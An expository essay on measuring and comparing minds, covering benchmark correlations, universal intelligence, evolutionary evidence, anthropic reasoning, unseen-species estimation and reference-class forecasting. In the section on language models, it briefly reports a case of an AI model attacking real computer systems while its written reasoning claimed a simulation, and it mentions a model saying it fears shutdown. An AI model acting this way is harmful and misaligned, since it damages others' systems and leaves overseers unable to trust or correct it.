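People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), researchers typically attribute 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores to g. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who sees human intelligence as a collection of more specific abilities. But Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, report wide agreement that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing.

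However, g describes differences between people, who share almost all of their mental machinery. The correlations between abilities don't necessarily hold for minds that work differently. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head probably has above-average reasoning ability, but a calculator that can do the same can't reason about anything outside arithmetic.

AI systems' scores on different tests are even more strongly correlated than people's. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks (standard tests of AI) in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI cites this as a reason to combine many benchmarks into a single "general capability" scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

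Researchers often summarise such data with the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between systems. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, this component's share of the total variation is r + (1 − r)/k, so ten tests with a correlation of 0.7 would give a share of 73%. The measured share was 79.4% in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, though the latter used only five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a similar method, factor analysis, and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks.

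Chance cannot explain these results. *One Capability or Many?* compared its first component with components from random data of the same shape. The real component captured as much variation as 9.53 average benchmarks, while 95% of the random ones captured less than 1.79 benchmarks' worth.

Even with a strong general factor, many pairs of systems have no outright ranking. Suppose ten abilities follow bell curves and every two abilities have a correlation of 0.68. One of two random systems will then be better at all ten about a third of the time, compared with one time in 512 if the abilities were independent. In the other two-thirds of cases, the ranking could depend on how the abilities are weighted.

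Some of the correlation comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing them raises the correlations. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both increase with age. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same year, but progress from year to year accounts for 70% of the variation in each. If both improve at the same pace, their correlation across all years will be 0.7. A forecaster could use this correlation to predict that next year's models will be better at most things, but it doesn't show that one ability requires the other.

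Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier studies with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. One of these studies found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a smaller one, of borderline significance, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that score highly on the smaller component are good at tasks that require a series of actions but weaker at vision and mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a project to measure AI abilities, attributes most of this disagreement to researchers including different systems and benchmarks.

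That choice limits what the correlations can show about minds in general. The systems in these data are mostly language models, which developers train in similar ways and for similar tasks. AlphaZero, which is superhuman at chess but cannot process language, would weaken the correlations if it were included with scores of zero on the language tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adds that many benchmarks may measure the same thing. A single scale therefore summarizes current language models' performance on current benchmarks well, but nobody knows how well it would work for other kinds of mind.

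### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to define a scale that does not depend on any particular population of minds. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described only by how it chooses actions in response to what it has observed.
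- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it measures success.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
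- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted total.

The weights favour agents that do well in simple environments. If there were just two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.113, while an agent that earned 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one would score about 0.063. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for this reason. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or less.

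Legg and Hutter's measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment. AIXI scores highest. It is an ideal agent that considers every environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a human would score. The brain is specialised for information from human senses, so some learning programs might score higher than a human.

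Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the original definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time.

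K depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment, but a change of just 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, although they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

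Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some unusual choice of machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that stops all rewards forever if the agent departs from the chosen behaviour. Another machine puts AIXI near the bottom. It gives almost all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call these results "entirely negative".

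They regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to allow only machines that an ordinary computer can simulate with a short program. This leaves a similar problem, because someone still has to choose which computer counts as ordinary.

Without weights on the environments, no agent ranks above any other. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents would ever act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards one of them forever from that point and never rewards the other. For similar reasons, critics of Legg and Hutter's ranking have cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not weight environments equally, which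 answers the objection but makes their ranking depend on the weights they chose.

Forecasters rarely need to compare minds across every environment a computer could simulate. In most real environments the past is some guide to the future, and an environment where one particular agent is punished for its first move would be unusual. Once a forecaster chooses the tasks that matter, such as designing drugs or proving theorems, one mind may clearly be more capable than another. A claim about how high the range of intelligence extends is therefore meaningful as long as the forecaster specifies which tasks it covers.

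### Large spaces and the minds that get built

The odds that a particular kind of mind will be built have almost nothing to do with its share of the space of possible minds, because somebody has to choose it or produce it by mistake while aiming at something else. A commenter called wedrifid makes this point in the discussion of MinibearRex's rerun of *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. People often argue that future AI will probably be very unlike us because the space is vast and humans occupy a tiny part of it. That would follow if minds were picked at random from the whole space, but they aren't.

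For comparison, chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, most of which look absurd, with several extra queens on the board. Players who are trying to win almost never reach these positions, so knowing how many there are is little help in predicting what the next game will look like.

To estimate how likely the next AI is to be strange, a forecaster has to take each way it might be made, multiply the probability that developers use that method by the probability that it produces a strange mind, and add the results. Suppose there is a 90% chance that developers will train the next system mainly on human text, which produces a strange mind 5% of the time, and a 10% chance that they will use some other method, which does so 60% of the time. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 10.5%. This holds even if 99.9% of possible designs are strange, because the calculation doesn't use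 that share.

The same reasoning can also suggest that AI minds will be strange. Kelly points out that people who wanted to fly first studied flapping wings but ended up with propellers and fixed wings, which no animal has. Training AI on tasks could similarly lead it away from human methods, because this training rewards whatever works. If it becomes a larger part of AI development, human minds will probably become a worse guide to the AI it produces.

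Disagreements about the size of the space of possible minds often come from different meanings of "possible". *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build, whether or not they ever do. One workable design, even one that nobody is likely to use, is enough to show that a mind could exist. Forecasting which minds will exist depends mostly on the processes that produce them. Known minds alone can't settle either question, since a design missing from among them may be impossible or may just be one that evolution and engineers have not reached.

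### Human scale and human profile

Forecasters can be anchored on human intelligence in two ways. Someone anchored on the human scale expects other minds to have close to human levels of ability. Someone anchored on the human profile expects other minds to have a human mixture of abilities and motives, at whatever level. Suppose the best human scores 10 on each of several abilities. A forecaster who predicts an AI that scores 1,000 on all of them is anchored only on the profile. One who predicts many kinds of mind with very uneven scores, none above 10, is anchored only on the scale.

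Either forecast could be right. An AI that learned from human writing may well have something like a human profile, and scores would stay below 10 if humans were already close to the limit of what is possible.

Anchoring on the human profile of abilities also leads people to misread tests of AI, because they assume that abilities go together in AI as they do in people. A person who can't tell a strawberry from a toy poodle probably can't do much else that requires good eyesight, but an image classifier that confuses them may identify thousands of other objects correctly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one bizarre error is therefore weak evidence against an AI's general intelligence, and that a high IQ score is weak evidence for it.

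The profile can also mislead people about the order of events. Schneider warns that anyone who expects AI to become just like a person before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. Even on a single scale, an AI could pass the human level without resembling a human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, but climbers can take different paths.

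Yudkowsky used a different picture to counter each kind of anchoring. He used the scale from amoeba to human to warn against underestimating how high intelligence can go, and the map of mind design space to warn against underestimating how much minds can differ. The two pictures are easy to confuse because both show humans as a dot.

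## What a small and related sample of minds can show

Most known minds belong to related species, so counting each species as a separate case overstates the evidence, as a pollster would by interviewing twenty members of one family. Biologists have the same problem when they compare species, and statisticians have worked out how to correct for it.

### How much twenty relatives are worth

Suppose a biologist wants to know the average value of some mental trait across all the lineages (lines of descent) that could have evolved, and measures it in n of them. Each measurement has variance σ², and shared ancestry gives every pair a correlation of r. The average of the n measurements then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while an average of k independent measurements would have variance σ²/k. Setting these equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would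 be equally informative:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With twenty lineages and a correlation r of 0.5, k is 20/10.5, so the twenty provide about as much information as two independent cases. Adding more lineages hardly helps, because k can never exceed 1/r, which here is two. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured r for minds.

In a real family tree, some pairs of species are more closely related than others. *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps* (2018) describes the two extremes: n species count as n observations if they all split from one ancestor at the same moment and then evolved separately, and as one observation if they are identical. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (Ané 2008) introduced an effective sample size for the trees in between. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek 2015) reports that it was only six for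 one tree of 49 mammal species. The figure would be the same if every pair of species had a correlation of about 0.15.

The effective sample size of six applies to estimates of an average or of the ancestor's value. Bartoszek proposes another measure, which adds up the part of each species' trait that can't be predicted from the other species. By that measure, the twenty lineages in the example count as about eleven independent lineages. We can learn little about the average possible mind from a family of related minds, but more about how minds within that family differ.

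Related lineages vary less than all possible lineages do. If σ² is the variance among all possible lineages and r is the correlation between related ones, the variance within a sample of relatives is σ²(1 − r) on average. The standard deviation in the sample is then about 71% of its true value when r is 0.5, and only 32% when r is 0.9. A forecaster who treats the variety among Earth's animals as the variety among possible minds therefore underestimates how much possible minds vary.

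Bartoszek repeats a warning from earlier biologists that, for traits a species either has or lacks, the number of independent cases can't exceed the number of times the trait changed. Thousands of mammal species make milk, but they count as one case because they inherited the ability from one ancestor.

Researchers can't determine how large r is for life as a whole using data from Earth. If every animal mind has some trait, it may be because all minds need it or because animals inherited it from a common ancestor, and the measurements would look the same either way. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need lineages that acquired the trait independently.

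### What evolved more than once

Convergent evolution is the separate development of similar traits in different lineages. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) review the main examples of convergent evolution in intelligence. The table gives their dates for each animal's last common ancestor with humans and adds some basic anatomy.

| Animal | Last common ancestor | Evolved separately | Inherited by both |
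|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus | at least 560 million years ago | large central nervous system, tool use, visual communication | neurons, light-sensitive proteins |
| Crow | about 300 million years ago | toolmaking, hiding food from thieves | the above, plus the basic vertebrate brain |
| Elephant | about 100 million years ago | tool use, number sense | the above, plus the layered mammalian cortex |
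| Chimpanzee | about 6 million years ago | relatively little | most of the brain's structure |

The chimpanzee is the animal most like us and the least useful as an independent case. Other primates are only slightly more useful. Capuchin monkeys in South America crack nuts with stones, as some chimpanzees do, but both inherited grasping hands and a primate brain.

The octopus is the best case because the ancestor it shares with humans was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and most of their neurons are in their arms. Crows also lack the six-layered cortex that mammals have. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Learning, memory and tool use have therefore appeared in brains with quite different layouts, which is evidence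 that these abilities do not require a brain like ours.

The list of clever animals is weaker evidence that abilities like theirs are common wherever there is life. Their wormlike ancestor also gave rise to roundworms and earthworms, which never developed large brains, so the list leaves out most of the lineages that had the same start. The clever animals also all began with neurons. Shulman and Bostrom point out that neurons evolved only once, so their evolution might have been extremely unlikely.

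The ancestor may also have passed on something less obvious that made large brains possible in several lineages. Eyes show how such an inheritance can be overlooked. Those of humans, octopuses and fruit flies all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and regulatory genes such as PAX6, that were already present in the common ancestor, yet their structures are so different that they look like a textbook case of convergence.

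Shulman's slides on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website describe three possible implications of the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such a start, the step from crow to human intelligence may be very hard, or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The animals can't settle which is right, because none of them reached the human level. Their failure to do so isn't strong evidence that the final step is hard, since the first species to develop technology may occupy the niche and prevent others from following.

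Convergence suggests that if animals on another planet have something like neurons and have to find varied food, some of them will probably learn, remember and use objects. It is much weaker evidence about their motives, and very weak evidence about minds that did not evolve.

### The case that had to be there

Humans are in the sample for a different reason from octopuses. Only an intelligent species can list known minds, so every such list includes at least one intelligent species, however rare such species are. Shulman and Bostrom examined how this selection effect bears on a popular argument about AI. Hans Moravec, David Chalmers and others had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too.

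The argument assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare two universes, one where most planets with life produce human-level intelligence and one where only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilization would find that evolution had produced it.

Philosophers disagree about what to infer from one's own existence. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, ten people are created, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people are created, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the set of people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms given heads but had only a 1% chance given tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers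 exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number favours heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads returns to one half.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes easy intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard intelligence before considering any fossil evidence. Even evidence favoring hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would barely change that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation.

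Under the self-sampling assumption, we cannot infer from the existence of human intelligence how hard it, or any step leading to it, was to evolve. Traits that observers do not need are still informative. Suppose echolocation occurs either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. Finding it on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first. Octopus intelligence is also informative, because humans would exist without it.

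The timing of evolution is also evidence of how many hard steps intelligence requires. Suppose there are n such steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ, so among planets that succeed, the share that finish within the first four-fifths of the available time is 0.8ⁿ. Earth finished at about that point, with about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left. The share is 51% for three hard steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty, so a history with dozens of hard steps is unlikely.

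This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson compared them to locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if they succeed. In the successful runs, a lock that would usually take a million years takes something like 12 to 18 minutes, about as long as any other hard lock. A single step of almost unlimited difficulty could therefore be hidden in our past.

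Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument still has strong support under the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support under self-sampling. But it also depends on the premise that engineers can solve a problem if evolution solved it without great luck. They use the number of neurons in the animal kingdom as a biological anchor for the computing power needed to rerun evolution. By their estimate, simulating a billion years of those neurons' activity within a year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. More efficient methods could reduce the requirement by a large but unknown factor.

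The selection effect also limits what humans can show about the variety of minds. Humans were bound to have the traits that an observer needs, but they also have other traits that evolved alongside them in our lineage. Pride or a fear of death may accompany intelligence in every lineage or only in ours, and we can't tell which from a single case.

### Empty regions on the map

Another way to use a small sample is to look at where it has gaps. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, arranged known systems on three diagrams, each with three axes:

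- systems without brains, such as slime moulds and single cells, by the complexity of their spatial structure, computation and development
- animals and artificial agents, by agency, interaction with other agents, and computational complexity
- pairings of a person with an AI system, by the AI's complexity, the person's control over the interaction, and the richness of the exchange

They place the systems relative to one another and state that the space is "not metric". A honeybee colony can be further along an axis than a termite colony, but the distance between them has no meaning. Stretching one end of the axis could make a gap look ten times as wide without changing the order of the systems. The diagrams can therefore show that some combination is missing, but not what share of possible minds is missing.

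The clearest gap is between animals and artificial systems, which cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. Solé and colleagues define agency by how much a system's own choices affect whether it continues to exist. A mouse that makes bad choices dies, while people can pause, copy or restart a program whatever it does. By this definition, a very capable AI can have little agency because somebody else keeps it running.

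Solé and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gaps. Evolution may never have reached a region because of the path it happened to take, physical constraints may rule the region out, or engineers may not have tried to build anything there. They say the gaps among brainless systems do not indicate impossible forms of cognition, but they also say the gaps in all three diagrams reflect deep constraints and trade-offs. Both could be true of different regions, but the diagrams alone do not show which applies where.

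Language models have already filled one gap on the third diagram, the region of complex AI and rich conversation, which proves that this combination was possible. Solé and colleagues suggest exploring other regions with hybrids of living and engineered parts. For instance, cerebral organoids, clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, usually stay poorly organised. They develop cortex-like layers when researchers supply them with a controlled flow of fluid, so their biology had not ruled the layers out.

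Proving that a region of the space of possible minds is impossible requires a theory. For example, light needs about 42 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, so no mind spread across the planet could combine information from opposite sides within ten milliseconds. Without such an argument, the best evidence is a record of failed attempts, and its strength depends on how independent they were. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of reaching a region that is accessible. Twenty independent attempts would all fail about 12% of the time. If shared ancestry makes the twenty equivalent to only two independent attempts, they would all fail 81% of the time, and their failure would be very weak evidence that the region is impossible.

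In 1966 the palaeontologist David Raup described coiled shells with a few measurable quantities, such as how fast the coil widens. Any combination of values specifies a shell that someone can draw, so biologists can ask whether a shell not found in nature would be too weak or too heavy. An empty point on a diagram of cognition does not specify a mind in this way, so nobody can test whether that mind would work.

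### Estimating what nobody has seen

Under the right conditions, statisticians can estimate how many kinds remain unseen. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes the formula that I. J. Good and George Toulmin later published. To estimate the number of new species from a second trip of equal length, the formula takes the number of species caught once, subtracts the number caught twice, adds the number caught three times, and so on. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and applying the formula to his full table gives an estimate of 75 new species.

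The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Suppose a trip catches a given species λ times on average, and that catches follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of missing the species on the first trip and catching it on the second is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)), which expands to e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). Apart from their signs, the terms of this product are the chances of catching the species once, twice, three times and so on during the first trip. Adding over all species gives the formula, which can be used without knowing any species' λ.

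Orlitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with letters. The word "bananas" has two letters that occur once (b and s), one that occurs twice (n) and one that occurs three times (a). The formula predicts 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 new letters in the next seven. If the next word is "sonatas", the new letters are o and t, so the prediction is right, though partly by luck with so few letters.

For a second sample t times as large as the first, each term is multiplied by a power of t. When the second sample is three times as large, the estimate is 3 × 2 − 9 × 1 + 27 × 1, or 24 new letters in a sample of 21, which is impossible. Orlitsky and colleagues showed how to damp the later terms and predict further ahead, but only for t up to a multiple of the logarithm of n, the size of the first sample. Ignoring a constant factor, their guaranteed error is n^(−1/t), on a scale where always guessing half the maximum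 scores at most 0.25. For a million observations, the guarantee is 0.001 when t is 2 but about 0.37 when t is 14, which makes it worthless. They also proved that no method can do substantially better for every possible distribution.

Statisticians have to assume something about the rare species to extrapolate further. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) uses a power law, under which new species keep turning up at a steadily falling rate. For "bananas" this predicts four new letters in the next 21, which is more sensible than 24. But the law also predicts that new letters will never run out, which is false for any alphabet. Estimating the total number of species, rather than the number the next trip will find, also requires an assumption about how rare the rarest species can be.

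The basic method for estimating unseen species assumes that each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Corbet's butterflies met this assumption, but known minds do not, because species are related, humans were certain to be included, and engineers keep changing the process that produces new minds. Even with butterflies, the method applies only to the population sampled, so Corbet could not have used his catch from Malaya to estimate how many species live in Brazil.

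Eriksson gives an example in which prediction is hopeless. All the animals live in a single cave, so an expedition finds either every species or none. New kinds of AI may arrive in a similar way, because a new method of building them can make a whole family of systems possible at once. Nobody could predict that family from earlier systems, much as nobody could have predicted the steel frame from the record heights of earlier buildings.

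There is also no agreed way to count kinds of mind. If ten known minds count as ten kinds, the formula predicts ten more from an equal sample, but if they count as five kinds with two minds each, it predicts minus five. The method therefore can't estimate how many kinds of mind remain unseen. It does provide a benchmark, since even a million independent observations support prediction only for a further sample a few times as large, and a forecaster of minds has far fewer observations.

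### Whether language models are new examples

Developers have trained many language models, but the models share much of their training text and most of their design. If every pair had a correlation of 0.8 on some trait, even a very large number of models would not provide more evidence about that trait than 1.25 independent cases. The models are also related to human minds, because they were trained on human text and feedback.

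Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, accept that this training should make much of a model's internal organisation resemble human concepts. But they argue that a model could also rely on "xeno-representations", distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. In one hypothetical example, the same internal feature responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, and a late branch in a computer program. "Broken expectation" roughly describes the feature, but the model may be tracking something more exact.

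Pierucci and colleagues argue partly from mathematics. If a model's internal states form an infinite set, there are more ways to divide them into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions have no finite description. This shows only that strange distinctions are possible, and they acknowledge that most of those divisions have no effect on what a model does.

Their point about research methods is stronger. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, collect labelled examples and look for a matching pattern inside the model. These methods find familiar concepts more easily than unfamiliar ones, so the record of what models contain also has a selection effect. That weakens the evidence that models think like people, but it isn't evidence that they think differently. All the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical.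 To find a real one, researchers would have to locate a stable internal pattern, show that changing it changes the model's behaviour, and then fail to describe it in human terms.

A model's written account of its reasoning does not reliably show what the model believes. Pierucci and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while attacking real computer systems. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring the model's beliefs from its written reasoning alone.

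Models could be similar because they learn about the same world, as well as because they learn from shared text. Some researchers think that increasingly capable models converge on one statistical picture of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data. Others corrected the measurements for model size and found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, although models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. If models trained on separate data do converge, their common structure is better evidence about other minds, because any mind that learns about the same world might acquire it.

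How much a language model counts as a new example therefore depends on the trait. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle and use it to do calendar arithmetic. The week repeats, so a mind that had never read human writing might well arrive at the same solution. A model that says it fears being switched off is much weaker evidence that minds in general fear death, because human writing is full of that fear.

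Developers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text without any mention of the trait. If the trait appeared in both, copying would be a less likely explanation. The filtering would be difficult, since a fear of death, for example, shapes many stories in which it is never mentioned. Systems that learn from something other than human writing, such as AlphaZero or newer models trained on recordings of canary song, avoid this problem but have so far been too narrow to show much about minds with general abilities.

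## Choosing a reference class for something new

Forecasters with too few known minds to generalize from can look elsewhere for comparisons. Human-level AI would be an invention, so they could compare it with other inventions. It is also a goal that a research field has pursued for about seventy years, a possible turning point in economic growth, and the subject of many failed predictions. Each description puts it in a different reference class with a different record, so the choice of class can determine the forecast.

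### One man in many classes

The English logician John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. His example was the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), will live to sixty-one. Smith belongs both to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and to the class of people with consumption, who tended to die sooner. Every person or event has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem. He recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics.

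A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of 10,000 Englishmen aged fifty reached sixty-one, but only 30% of the 50 who had consumption did. The 30% is a better guide to Smith, even though its standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. If only four of the consumptives shared Smith's occupation and one of them reached sixty-one, the figure for that class is 25%, but one more death would have made it zero.

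Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that all the main interpretations of probability face a version of the problem, not just those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which facts about Smith should guide that belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that changing the interpretation does not solve the problem.

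According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small across a large set of predictions, although they can't solve it for an individual. For example, an insurer can check whether about 30% of the clients it gave a 30% chance of survival survived, and repeat the check for smokers or miners. Someone forecasting the first human-level AI can't run this check because there is only one case.

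### The outside view

People who plan a project usually take the inside view, predicting from the details of the particular case. They list the steps, imagine how each will go and add up the time. Taking the outside view means setting the steps aside at first and looking at how long similar projects took. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They then anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, which makes the predictions too optimistic.

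Kahneman's best-known example of the outside view is a textbook on judgement and decision-making that he helped to write in the 1970s. The team expected to finish in about two years. Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the forecast based on comparable teams a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He argues for the outside view on the grounds that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

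The reference class is only a starting point. Someone guessing a woman's height should start with the average for women in her city, then raise the guess on learning that her son is the starting center on his high school basketball team. Fox likewise compared his colleagues with the earlier teams and thought they were slightly worse than average. The outside view therefore replaces the plan with an anchor that deserves more weight.

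Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which uses the record of similar projects to correct the forecast for a new one. *The outside view* describes how Flyvbjerg's database of major projects supplied the class for decisions about the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. Demand for rail projects in such data typically falls 51% short of the forecast. (The Edinburgh tram went far over budget anyway, but one project can't refute a method that corrects an average.)

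Reference class forecasting suits railways because many have been finished, their results were recorded, and planners keep making errors in the same direction. The American Planning Association, quoted in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, recommended using it in addition to traditional methods for non-routine projects. A city's first tram is non-routine for that city, but planners can compare it with the hundreds built in other cities, whereas the first mind of a new kind would have no earlier examples anywhere.

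People often overlook the usual outcome unless someone asks about it. Theresa Kelly (2015) presented experiments in which participants predicted the winners of sports games. Some first said which team would usually win, and others started with the game at hand. In a study of 35 games, the first group picked the team with the better record 78.3% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the second. In another study, of 15 games, the figures were 89.9% and 82.5%. The effect is modest, but asking the question takes almost no effort. It works only if there is a usual outcome to think about.

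### Hanson's argument from economic growth

In 2008 Robin Hanson applied the outside view to machine intelligence, and Yudkowsky objected. They argued on a shared blog in June and again at length from November. The second debate fills most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's argument has four steps:

1. Growth has been steady for long periods, interrupted by a few sudden switches to a much faster rate. The switches came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.
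2. These switches resemble one another in how much they raised the growth rate and how little warning they gave.
3. Machine intelligence is the most plausible cause of another switch.
4. The next switch will therefore probably resemble the earlier ones.

Hanson wrote in *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), that each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* quotes Hanson's conclusion that it would soon double in a week to a month. These figures don't quite match, because growth 60 to 250 times as fast would mean doubling in three weeks to three months. Either way, this outside view predicts a far bigger change than most people's inside views do.

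Hanson also used the earlier switches to predict who would benefit. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry left much more for latecomers. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, which let competitors copy the leader. From this and other work on economic growth, he concluded that no single AI was likely to gain overwhelming power suddenly. He put the chance of one hand-coded system doing so at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

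Having few past cases weakens the second step even if all the switches had the same causes. If n past cases and one new case come from the same distribution, and no two are equal, the chance that the new one falls between the smallest and the largest of the past ones is (n − 1)/(n + 1). That is one in three for two past cases, 60% for four and 85% for twelve. Hanson's article gives a range of 60 to 250, citing the pattern of "the past two" transitions. A third transition drawn from the same distribution would have a two in three chance of falling outside that range.

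It is also not obvious which transitions to count. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *The Weak Inside View* objected that there were many more than four, including the evolution of multicellular life, and suggested that the next might already have happened with the internet. Adding or removing a transition changes the typical size of a jump and the typical time between jumps.

### Yudkowsky's reply

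Yudkowsky rejected extrapolating from the earlier switches to machine intelligence. He thought an outside view works when the cases are causally similar, as with writing textbooks or Christmas shopping. Engineers can also predict some new things precisely from their parts, as they did with the first Moon rocket. For a new thing whose parts nobody understands that well, Yudkowsky recommended a "weak inside view", which means thinking about the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the support clearly favors one side.

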